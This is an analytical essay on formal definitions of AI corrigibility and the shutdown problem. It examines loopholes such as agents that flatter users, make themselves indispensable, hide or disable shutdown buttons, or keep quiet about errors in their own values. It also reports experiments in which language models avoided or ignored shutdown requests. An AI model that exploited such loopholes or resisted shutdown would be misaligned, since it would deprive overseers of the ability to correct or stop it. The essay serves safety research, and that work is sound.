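An agent can obey every shutdown request and still leave people worse off, so Carey and Everitt propose three conditions. H = 0 means that a person asks the agent to shut down, and S = 0 means that it shuts down. U is the outcome's value to the person, U_off is what that value would be if the agent shut down, and e is her evidence.

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone makes the request, the agent shuts down, even in situations where the person would not have made it.
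- **Vigilance:** if E[U | e] < E[U_off | e], then H = 0. The person asks for a shutdown whenever her evidence makes it the better option. She may also ask at other times.
- **Caution:** E[U_off] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down does no harm on average, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

With an agent that meets all three requirements, the person's average outcome is never worse than neutral. If carrying on would be worse for her than shutting down, she asks the agent to shut down, it obeys, and she gets U_off. Otherwise, carrying on gives her at least U_off. Her average outcome is therefore at least the average of U_off, which is at least 0.

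They also describe a case in which an agent built on indifference obeys but the person is not vigilant. In a version with invented numbers, a chat program gets 1 unit of U_N for a day of conversation, or 1.1 if it flatters its user. Half the time the program is good for her, which she values at 2, and half the time it is bad for her, which she values at −6. She can tell which, and without flattery she switches it off whenever it is bad, so her average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. If the program flatters her, she can't bring herself to switch it off in half of the bad cases, and her average falls to 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−6) = −0.5.

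Under utility indifference, the program scores each plan by the U_N it would yield if nobody asked for a shutdown, so it chooses to flatter the human, which scores 1.1. It shuts down whenever she asks. It would flatter her just as much if flattery had no effect on her requests, so it has no incentive to prevent or cause one. It also builds no other machines and otherwise maximizes U_N. It therefore meets all five of the 2015 requirements for corrigibility, even though she would have been better off if it had never been switched on.

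The 2015 description in words doesn't clearly forbid this either, because it rules out *attempts* to manipulate the programmers, and the program isn't attempting to affect her requests. Carey and Everitt note that the original notion was partly about an agent's intentions, whereas theirs is about its behaviour and the consequences. They prefer their version because one can test behaviour without looking inside the agent.

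Caution covers a different way of avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent takes over the ventilation of a sealed building so that nobody can breathe without it. Leaving the agent on is worth −10 to the occupants, and switching it off is worth −50. They never ask for a shutdown, so the agent is obedient and they are vigilant, but the agent has made itself indispensable. It fails caution, the third condition, because U_off is −50. At the construction site, caution also requires the agent to arrange the work so that stopping it does no harm on average.

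The new conditions have gaps as well. Vigilance depends on the evidence the person has, so it doesn't guarantee that she knows much. For example, a program might be worth 2 or −1 to her with equal probability and hide which. Leaving it on is worth 0.5 on average, and shutting it down is worth 0, so she counts as vigilant if she never asks for a shutdown. If she knew which case she was in, she would switch it off half the time and average 1. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but their definition seems to allow this example.

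The paper acknowledges that its conditions permit some other kinds of manipulation. An agent could meet them while curing cancer and manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as people still gain overall. The conditions also don't require useful work. An agent that always shuts itself down immediately meets all three if the shutdown is harmless, although it would fail the 2015 list's requirements because it causes its own shutdown and neglects U_N.

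The larger difficulty is that vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of U, which is what the person really wants. An author can state U in an invented example. Carey and Everitt point out that designers of a real system who knew U could build an agent that maximizes it, and would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. They also say that an algorithm that takes U as an input would be unsatisfactory, because a corrigible system was supposed to help people even when its utility function contained errors. Designers might approximate these conditions, for instance by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person or by rewarding agents for actions that people can reverse.

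### The chance of a press and the reason for it

Thornley asks that an agent not try to prevent or cause the pressing of its button, whereas the 2015 list is worded in terms of incentives. He explains that his theorems cover a wider class of agents than expected utility maximizers, and that they show when an agent will act on an incentive to interfere with the button. He studies situations with three options: leaving the button alone, trying to prevent a press and trying to cause one. These options differ only in how likely they make a press.

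Another reader of the theorems suspected that the probability of a press was the wrong thing to look at. A competent agent will lower that probability by doing good work, and in the best possible world nobody would want to press the button. The reader argued that people need to preserve the causal link between bad outcomes and the press. If an agent has hidden the button and then notices that everyone is unhappy, it should probably press the button at once, rather than only as often as people used to.

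Suppose that, in the factory robot example, something goes wrong on one day in ten, and the supervisors press the button on exactly those days.

| Situation | Chance of a press on a good day | Chance of a press on a bad day | Overall chance of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisors control the button | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| The robot gives the button to a random device | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The robot works more carefully and halves the number of bad days | 0% | 100% | 5% |

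The random device makes the button nearly useless even though the overall chance of a press stays at 10%, while careful work halves that chance and leaves the button as useful as before. The reader took the first idea to an extreme, in which an AI that must keep the probability constant kills everyone, because people's reactions disturb it most, and replaces them with a random number generator. In a milder version, the AI spreads fears about AI while secretly improving people's lives, so that they press the button as often as they used to.

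Thornley agreed that agents shouldn't keep the probability constant in every situation, but replied that his theorem covers only situations where an agent can influence nothing except that probability. In those situations, he wants the agent to have no preference among its options, because an agent with a preference would resist attempts to shut it down. This answers the objection to the theorem. But his requirement in words, that the agent not try to prevent or cause a press, isn't limited to those situations. Designers would still have to say whether a robot that works carefully to keep its supervisors content is trying to prevent a press.

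The reader went further and argued that if the button should be pressed exactly when the AI is untrustworthy, anyone who can tell that this link is intact already has a definition of a trustworthy AI and could build one without a button. Carey and Everitt's remark about U is similar. In both cases, the better the requirement captures the button's purpose, the more designers have to know about what they built the button to avoid specifying.

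### Should an agent ever invite its own shutdown?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad starts from Thornley's version and makes three changes. The agent must respond to any shutdown request, whether or not there is a button. The requirements apply only in specified circumstances, because people may want different behaviour in different situations. He also removes the ban on the agent causing shutdown requests, since he does not assume it is undesirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

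Suppose the factory robot discovers that its process is about to release a poisonous gas and that it can't stop the process on its own. If it tells the supervisor, she will press the button. Under the ban, it may tell her only if it has some reason other than getting the button pressed. Most people would want the robot to warn her whatever its reason, and many would be glad if it wanted her to press the button.

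Removing the ban permits the warning, but it also removes the clause that forbade an agent to do harm in order to get switched off. A narrower change would let an agent cause the button to be pressed only by giving people accurate information about a danger. Designers would then need to distinguish honest warnings from manipulative ones, a problem that definitions of manipulation have not solved.

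Thorstad's purpose also differs from that of the earlier writers. He examines arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so he is interested in cases where the agent's actions would lead to one. An unnecessary shutdown does little harm by comparison. Designers of a warehouse robot have more reason to keep the ban, because the robot might repeatedly seek its own shutdown.

Thorstad also disputes what counts as useful work. Cullen and colleagues, who build on Thornley's ideas, train agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown. As Thorstad describes their measure, an agent is fully useful if it collects as many coins as possible in whatever time it has. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or delay its shutdown and collect ten coins in five steps. An agent trained this way does each half the time and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent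 always delays and gets 10, yet the measure rates both as fully useful.

Thorstad thinks this gives up a lot for safety, and says Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from the ordinary notion of usefulness. Part of the loss is intended, because an agent that delays its shutdown to collect more coins is resisting shutdown. But an agent that recharges its battery to finish a job also lengthens its working life, and its owners would want it to recharge.

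### Updates through the proper channel

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) widens the requirement from shutdown to any change of goal. The paper treats shutdown as a kind of goal update, and a goal update as similar to shutting an agent down and replacing it with another. It calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that the goal would survive updates sent through designated channels would not change the agent's best actions. The definition is limited to these channels because people don't want an agent to accept a new goal from just anyone.

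According to Hudson, each earlier design had limitations. The off-switch game works only for an agent that already tries to maximize a person's utility, and building such an agent is itself an unsolved problem. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible learners need a model of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal. Thornley's later approach can reduce performance, and it leads an agent to treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Hudson argues that nobody had shown how to make an arbitrary goal corrigible without losing performance.

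The proposed remedy lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. If the agent accepts an update, it receives the reward it would have received for refusing, plus a small bonus. Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, which is worth 10 if it refuses all updates, or make a detour to disable the shutdown signal, which is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting updates scores 10.1, while the detour scores at most 9.1, so the robot goes straight and shuts down if asked.

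If the disabling switch lies on the direct route, however, the robot can flip it on the way and still score 10.1. Hudson concedes in a footnote that the method doesn't discourage blocking updates when this doesn't lower the agent's score, and advises designers to make sure that blocking always lowers it. The 2015 proof left the same tie between blocking and not blocking. An agent that flips the switch when the scores are tied has no incentive to flip it and therefore violates neither Hudson's definition nor the ban on incentives, but the advice in the footnote shows that Hudson doesn't want this to happen.

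Hudson says that the method meets four of the 2015 requirements and that an extension covers obedient successors. The method addresses only one of Carey and Everitt's conditions, obedience. Hudson suggests putting the other two into the original goal, but the designers of 2015 didn't trust that goal. The flattering chat program would keep flattering after the transformation, because flattery is worth 1.1 to it whether it refuses or accepts updates.

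### Requests that language models ignored

The same uncertainty about what people want affects experiments on real systems. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind tested three leading models, the resistance disappeared if they told the models exactly how to shut themselves down, by continuing to ask for the next problem, or if they gave a reason for the shutdown. Thorstad concludes that the original results are weak evidence of resistance to clear requests, since the models had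 orders to finish a task and no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more. This fairly describes what the models had been told, but none of the 2015 requirements makes an exception for unexplained requests, and in an emergency people may not have time to explain.

A newer test includes the missing instructions. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and gave seven models a way to check whether each request carried the operator's signature. The models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of programming tasks, 3.6% in a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with software developers. Some carried on after the check had confirmed the signature. One model, Kimi K3, postponed its shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

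Biyani and colleagues also ran the test without signatures. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B ignored 47.5% of genuine requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 4%. But when the researchers planted shutdown requests in files the models read while working, and the models should have carried on, Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 and Qwen for none. A requirement to shut down on request doesn't specify whose requests count. The 2015 model didn't need to specify this, because only the programmers or the agent itself could press the button.

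The researchers also had to decide what counted as stopping when they scored the answers. In 18.5% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop without asking for a delay, but chose the command for postponing a shutdown instead of the command for stopping. The researchers counted these as failures. A supervisor who cares whether the machine stops would agree with that scoring, but one who is worried about defiance might see only a clumsy reply.

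### Did the designers have a settled intention?

The versions agree on less than their shared vocabulary suggests.

| Should the agent ... | Soares and colleagues' list | *Human Control* | Thornley | Thorstad | Hudson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shut down on request? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in specified circumstances | Yes, through designated channels |
| leave people free to make the request? | Yes | When shutdown would be better | Yes | Yes, in specified circumstances | Yes, if blocking it has a price |
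| avoid causing the request? | Yes | Not required | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| make sure that people ask when they should? | Not required | Yes | Not required | Not required | Left to the original goal |
| make sure that shutdown is harmless? | Not required | Yes | Not required | Not required | Left to the original goal |
| otherwise do useful work? | Yes | Not required | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these differences arise because the writers had different purposes. Thornley and Thorstad both narrow the problem deliberately, so leaving out a condition doesn't mean they reject it. Thorstad presents the four-part description of corrigibility as the original shutdown problem, although Soares and colleagues used that name for the narrower task involving the shutdown button.

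Whether something counts as a gap can still depend on the version of the requirements. The arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails clearly breaks the 2015 ban on causing a press. It breaks neither of Thorstad's clauses about requests, even if they are extended beyond catastrophes. A critic with only his version would have to argue that an agent that switches itself off half the time isn't pursuing its goals competently, even though the agent's own utility function ranks the arm first.

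Thorstad still might not welcome the arm. His stated reason for dropping the ban concerns agents whose actions would lead to catastrophe, and a coin toss has nothing to do with that. None of these writers defends the arm as good behaviour. In cases like this, the designers' intention seems more definite than any sentence they wrote to express it, so a critic can reasonably say that the formula missed it.

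In other cases, people agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the behaviour is a failure. Examples are the car that hides its switch from a toddler and the AI that sees a hand reaching for its button. There is no agreed requirement for these cases, so anyone who calls the behaviour a failure is proposing one.

Soares and colleagues acknowledged of their own list that "there is some question about exactly which behaviors should be incentivized". They left open whether the agent on the building site should halt at once or stay to take the building down. Since they had not yet formed an intention on this point, neither choice could have gone against it.

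## How far can formal checking go in finding such gaps?

A program can search formal definitions for gaps without any information about their designers, as long as someone specifies what to look for. It can list every policy in a small model, remove a theorem's premises one at a time, or test whether something useless would satisfy a condition.

### Eight policies and one button

Suppose a robot has two actions, working and idling. It chooses one, sees whether its supervisors press the shutdown button, and chooses again. The work sometimes alarms the supervisors, so they press the button 50% of the time if the robot starts by working and 10% of the time if it starts by idling. A policy specifies the robot's first action, its action after a press, and its action if there is no press. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies, and a program can test them all.

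One property to test is that the robot idles after a press. Another is that its first action neither raises nor lowers the chance of a press. To test the second, the program also needs a baseline, which could be the 10% chance of a press if the robot does nothing or the 50% chance if it works normally. Each row below covers two policies, because neither property depends on what the robot does when there is no press.

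| First action | After a press | Stops when pressed? | Same chance of a press as idling? | Same chance as normal work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Idle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Work | Work | No | No | Yes |
| Idle | Idle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Idle | Work | No | Yes | No |

If the baseline is doing nothing, a robot that starts its ordinary job causes button presses, so only a robot that starts by idling can pass. If the baseline is normal work, the working robot passes and the idle one fails, because idling prevents presses. None of the eight policies passes under both baselines. The program can compute these results, but a person has to choose the baseline.

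Listing every policy also quickly becomes impractical. With three choices instead of two there are 128 policies, with four there are 32,768, and with six there are more than nine billion billion. Solving a model backwards avoids the full list, but someone still has to specify which property the program should test.

### Missing premises and empty conditions

A program can test whether a theorem depends on a premise by deleting it and searching for a case where the other premises hold but the conclusion fails. Suppose the theorem says that the factory robot does best by working normally. If the program deletes the premise that shutdown is worth as much as an undisturbed day, it finds the earlier case in which the robot hides a fault. If it instead deletes the premise that hiding or faking a fault takes effort, it finds a case where doing so is as good for the robot as working normally.

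Each result shows that the claim needs the premise, but not whether the premise holds for a real robot. The program also can't delete an assumption that nobody listed. In the model's original set-up, the robot observed only the button. The coin-and-arm example depends on changing that set-up, and there are endless ways to do so.

A condition can also hold for a reason that makes it worthless. "If someone presses the button, the robot idles" is true of a robot that has bolted a cover over its button, because nobody can press it. A program can detect this by checking whether anyone ever presses the button. It can also test the condition on a robot that always idles, which would pass.

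### A proof about a fixed list of values

Nayebi's framework suits these checks because he states his premises in full. It ranks deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact above the task. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game always waits for a person's approval, however often that person errs. The top-ranked term in this game gives the agent 1 point for waiting and subtracts 1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. He also proves that a corrigible agent can do harm on average and that a beneficial agent can fail to be corrigible.

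The truthfulness term gives the agent 1 point if every statement it makes is true. An agent that says nothing also gets the point, because it has made no false statements.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, and here the premises turn out to be very restrictive. Later rewards shrink by a factor γ each round, α₁ to α₅ are the weights of the five terms, and B is the largest possible task utility. The theorem assumes that a safety margin, which is always smaller than α₄, exceeds

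2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅).

His other conditions make the sum in brackets larger than 4.5α₄, so the assumption can hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means γ is below 0.1. A reward three rounds away then counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, so the theorem covers only agents that hardly plan ahead.

The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is narrower still. It holds only if the agent's worst-case task utility is at least B, the maximum possible, and what the agent has learned contains no error. A third part of the theorem limits the chance of losing control of the agent, but over ten rounds it guarantees only that the chance of losing nearly all control is at most about 95%. Agents that don't meet these conditions might still behave well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

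The choice of baseline also matters in this framework. The term for switch access penalizes any difference between the switch's expected condition after the agent's action and its condition if the agent had done nothing. The 2025 version assumes that the world would stay frozen if the agent did nothing, while Nayebi's workshop version of February 2026 lets the world keep changing. Suppose the switch has a 10% chance of failing on its own next round, and the agent could propose to protect it. With the frozen baseline, the agent loses 0.1 points for leaving the switch unprotected and nothing for protecting it. The newer baseline reverses these penalties. If the switch has already broken, the agent loses a full point for repairing it under both versions.

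The newer version also penalizes an agent for getting people to change its values. Suppose an agent discovers an error in its values and knows that its programmers would correct it as soon as they heard. The agent loses points for impact if it reports the error, but it loses none by keeping quiet, which still satisfies the truthfulness term. Neither keeping quiet nor leaving the switch broken meets the 2015 description in words, but Nayebi's proofs can still be correct because they take the list of values as given.

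Nayebi also considers an agent that an attacker has rewritten. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break his conditions. For any computer program P, one can build an agent that breaks one of the conditions if P finishes running and otherwise idles. A program that could check every agent could therefore be used to determine whether P ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve for every P. Some agents can still be checked, such as the robot with eight policies.

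Checking whether an agent is safe becomes possible when the check covers only a limited number of steps. Nayebi states that a randomized procedure can then decide this quickly, without revealing anything else about the agent to the person checking. An agent that first misbehaves one step after the limit still passes. His definition of safety also requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero, which trial runs can't establish. If an agent misbehaves once in a billion runs, a million runs have about a 0.1% chance of exposing it.

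### Is it the right specification?

Proving that a system meets its specification means comparing two formal objects. To establish that the specification itself is right, we have to compare it with its purpose, which may exist only in people's heads or in loose prose.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives his four criteria. The new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one to preserve its intended uses, and fruitful for theory. Among concepts that do well on these three, the simplest is best. The similarity doesn't have to be complete. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish, although the everyday word had covered them, because the narrower concept was more useful.

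By Carnap's criteria, the five requirements of 2015 do well on exactness and fruitfulness, since they made theorems possible, and leaving out repairs wasn't automatically a mistake. Nobody is harmed when a biologist's definition of "fish" excludes whales, but an agent built to a definition that omits repairs may leave its shutdown switch broken. Similarity to the informal concept therefore deserves more weight when people will build machines from the definition.

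Carnap's work on evidence suggests a way to handle the two baselines. "Evidence confirms a hypothesis" can mean that the evidence makes the hypothesis probable, or only that it makes it more probable than before. Mixing the two meanings had led to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other, and Carnap avoided this by defining them separately. Designers could likewise define one kind of causing a press relative to idling and another relative to normal work. That removes the contradiction, but they would still have to decide which kind to forbid. Under Carnap's approach, a vague concept has no single correct replacement, and designers can't use the proposed definition itself to determine which replacement suits their purpose.

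The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from imprecise language and disappear once the language is exact. That reply doesn't help much with corrigibility, because a machine that people can't switch off is still a problem when the language is exact.

*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) describes how counterexamples change definitions. In an imaginary classroom, pupils discuss Euler's claim that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher's proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, as if it were rubber. *Grappling with Monsters* (Campbell) lists some of the solids that break this formula, including a small cube sitting on a larger one, which has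 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, and a shape like a picture frame. A frame made of four mitred pieces has 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

The class could give up the claim or declare that a frame is not a real polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. It could also find the step of the proof that fails, which is cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat. Nobody can do this with the frame, so the claim becomes a theorem about solids for which it is possible. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes Lakatos's account of the stages, in which the improved theorem replaces the original guess and introduces a new concept.

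Mathematicians lose little by restricting Euler's formula to suitable solids. Designers can likewise respond to a counterexample by restricting a corrigibility theorem to agents that observe only a button. The theorem is then true, but it doesn't cover agents that observe more, which people will still build. Designers could instead change the definition of corrigibility or redesign the agent, and the counterexample doesn't show which of the three they should choose.

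### Machines that translate into formal language

Machines now do some of the translation from prose into formal language, and the best measurements of how well this works come from mathematics. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has a checker that verifies whether a statement is well formed and a proof is valid. The checker can't verify whether a formal statement has the same meaning as the textbook statement it translates.

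Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested how well eight systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10. Their own system, a version of GPT-5.2 with access to search and Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that Lean accepted, but only 131 of them counted as faithful. Three human reviewers examined the other 67 and by majority confirmed 54 as real errors, so at least 27% of the accepted translations misstated the text.

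The error messages caused much of this. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that Lean accepted, and the judges rejected 9 of them. With error messages alone, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. The messages helped it produce many more faithful translations, 127 instead of 45, but also many more that Lean accepted even though they didn't match the original meaning.

A formal check could find some errors. In one translation, a condition about loops was true of every function, so a test for trivial conditions would catch the error. Another translation concerned a set of matrices that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each. According to the textbook, such a set contains the identity matrix. But Lean's library assigns the inverse 0 to any matrix that has no inverse, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions and lacks the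 identity. A search for counterexamples could find this set. The three human reviewers disagreed about how faithful this translation was, scoring it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

These checks miss an error if it produces a different theorem that is true and not trivial. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) notes that a translation can pass every test based on later theorems and still not match the text. It also reports that comparison with a fixed reference translation can reject correct statements that are formulated differently.

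Language models detect unfaithful translations fairly well. On 59 translations by another system, the two judges' verdict matched the human majority 54 times, compared with 45 for an earlier automatic method. The translators have also improved. GPT-5.2, judging alone, accepted 83% of first attempts by the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that Lean had accepted, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4. These figures may overstate how well the newer models translate, since they could have seen the textbooks in training, Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

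As translators improve, a judge's rejections become less reliable. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 79% of the translations it rejects are unfaithful if 30% of all translations are unfaithful, but only 8% if 1% are.

Requirements for corrigibility are probably harder to translate into formal language than theorems, because textbooks define their terms, while nobody has fixed the meaning of "cause a press". Even in mathematics, the text alone may not be enough to judge a translation. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gives its evaluator relevant passages from elsewhere and a separate list of implicit assumptions. *MechAlign* (2026) describes a test of whether evaluators notice when they have too little context to judge.

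### Reasons to avoid modelling people

If translation needs so much background, one might give the checker a detailed model of what people want. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI urge caution about such models and call for more research on advanced AI that works without modelling people's preferences, approval or thinking.

Their main reason is that people need an independent way to check a system's work. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network and people judge the plan. If the system has no model of the judges, their approval is decent evidence that the plan is good. If it has such a model, it may have found a plan with flaws the judges tend to miss. They compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject.

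For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 possible designs are good, and the judges approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. They approve 90 good designs and 45 bad ones, so 67% of the approved designs are good. If a system knows the judges well enough to get half of the bad designs approved, the judges approve 90 good designs and 450 bad ones, so only 17% of the approved designs are good.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A sign error is probably more dangerous in a goal about what people want than in a goal about puzzles. A system that predicts people's mistakes is close in design to one that exploits those mistakes. They add that a detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. A system trained to predict people might also develop parts with goals of their own, though they think this is only slightly more likely than in other systems.

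Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding models of people has serious drawbacks. Without such a model, it is unclear how to direct a powerful system towards anything useful, and explicit specifications usually omit things that people care about. Designers also can't easily keep out all information about people, since a transport network exists for people to use and even a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive.

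These arguments support using mechanical checks alongside human judgment. A program that lists eight policies produces the same output whatever its readers hope to find. A gap-finder trained on what designers find convincing might report persuasive problems and miss the ones designers tend to overlook. But the program finds only violations of the properties it is given, a weakness that Kumar and Garrabrant recognise in explicit specifications.

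### Does reading a requirement already model an intention?

One might object that even a checker that works only from written requirements has a partial model of human intentions. The requirement "The agent must not cause the pressing of its button" records something that particular people wanted, and a checker that applies it to a new case uses that record to infer what they would reject.

How far a program can go in finding such gaps depends on the form in which it receives the requirement. If a person has already turned the requirement into a formula and chosen the baseline, the program only compares numbers, whatever they describe. The formula partly reflects what its writer intended, but the program can't use it to infer anything else the writer wanted. Given Nayebi's term for switch access, the program would report that repairing a broken switch loses a point, but nothing in the formula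 would indicate that this is a problem.

A system that reads the English sentence has to choose the baseline itself, so it needs some idea of why people would forbid an agent to cause a button press. The matrix example requires similar knowledge on a smaller scale, about what the writer meant but not about what the writer wants from a machine. To notice that the translation has lost something, a reader has to know that people who mention a matrix's inverse usually assume the matrix has one.

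The objection is therefore right about checkers that read prose. It doesn't apply to a checker that receives formulas, but only because a person has already interpreted the requirement. Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned with how much a system knows about people, and a program given one formula knows far less about them than a language model trained on human writing. The models that judged the Lean translations could draw on what they had learned about how mathematicians write, so their success doesn't show that a checker could do as well with only the written statement.
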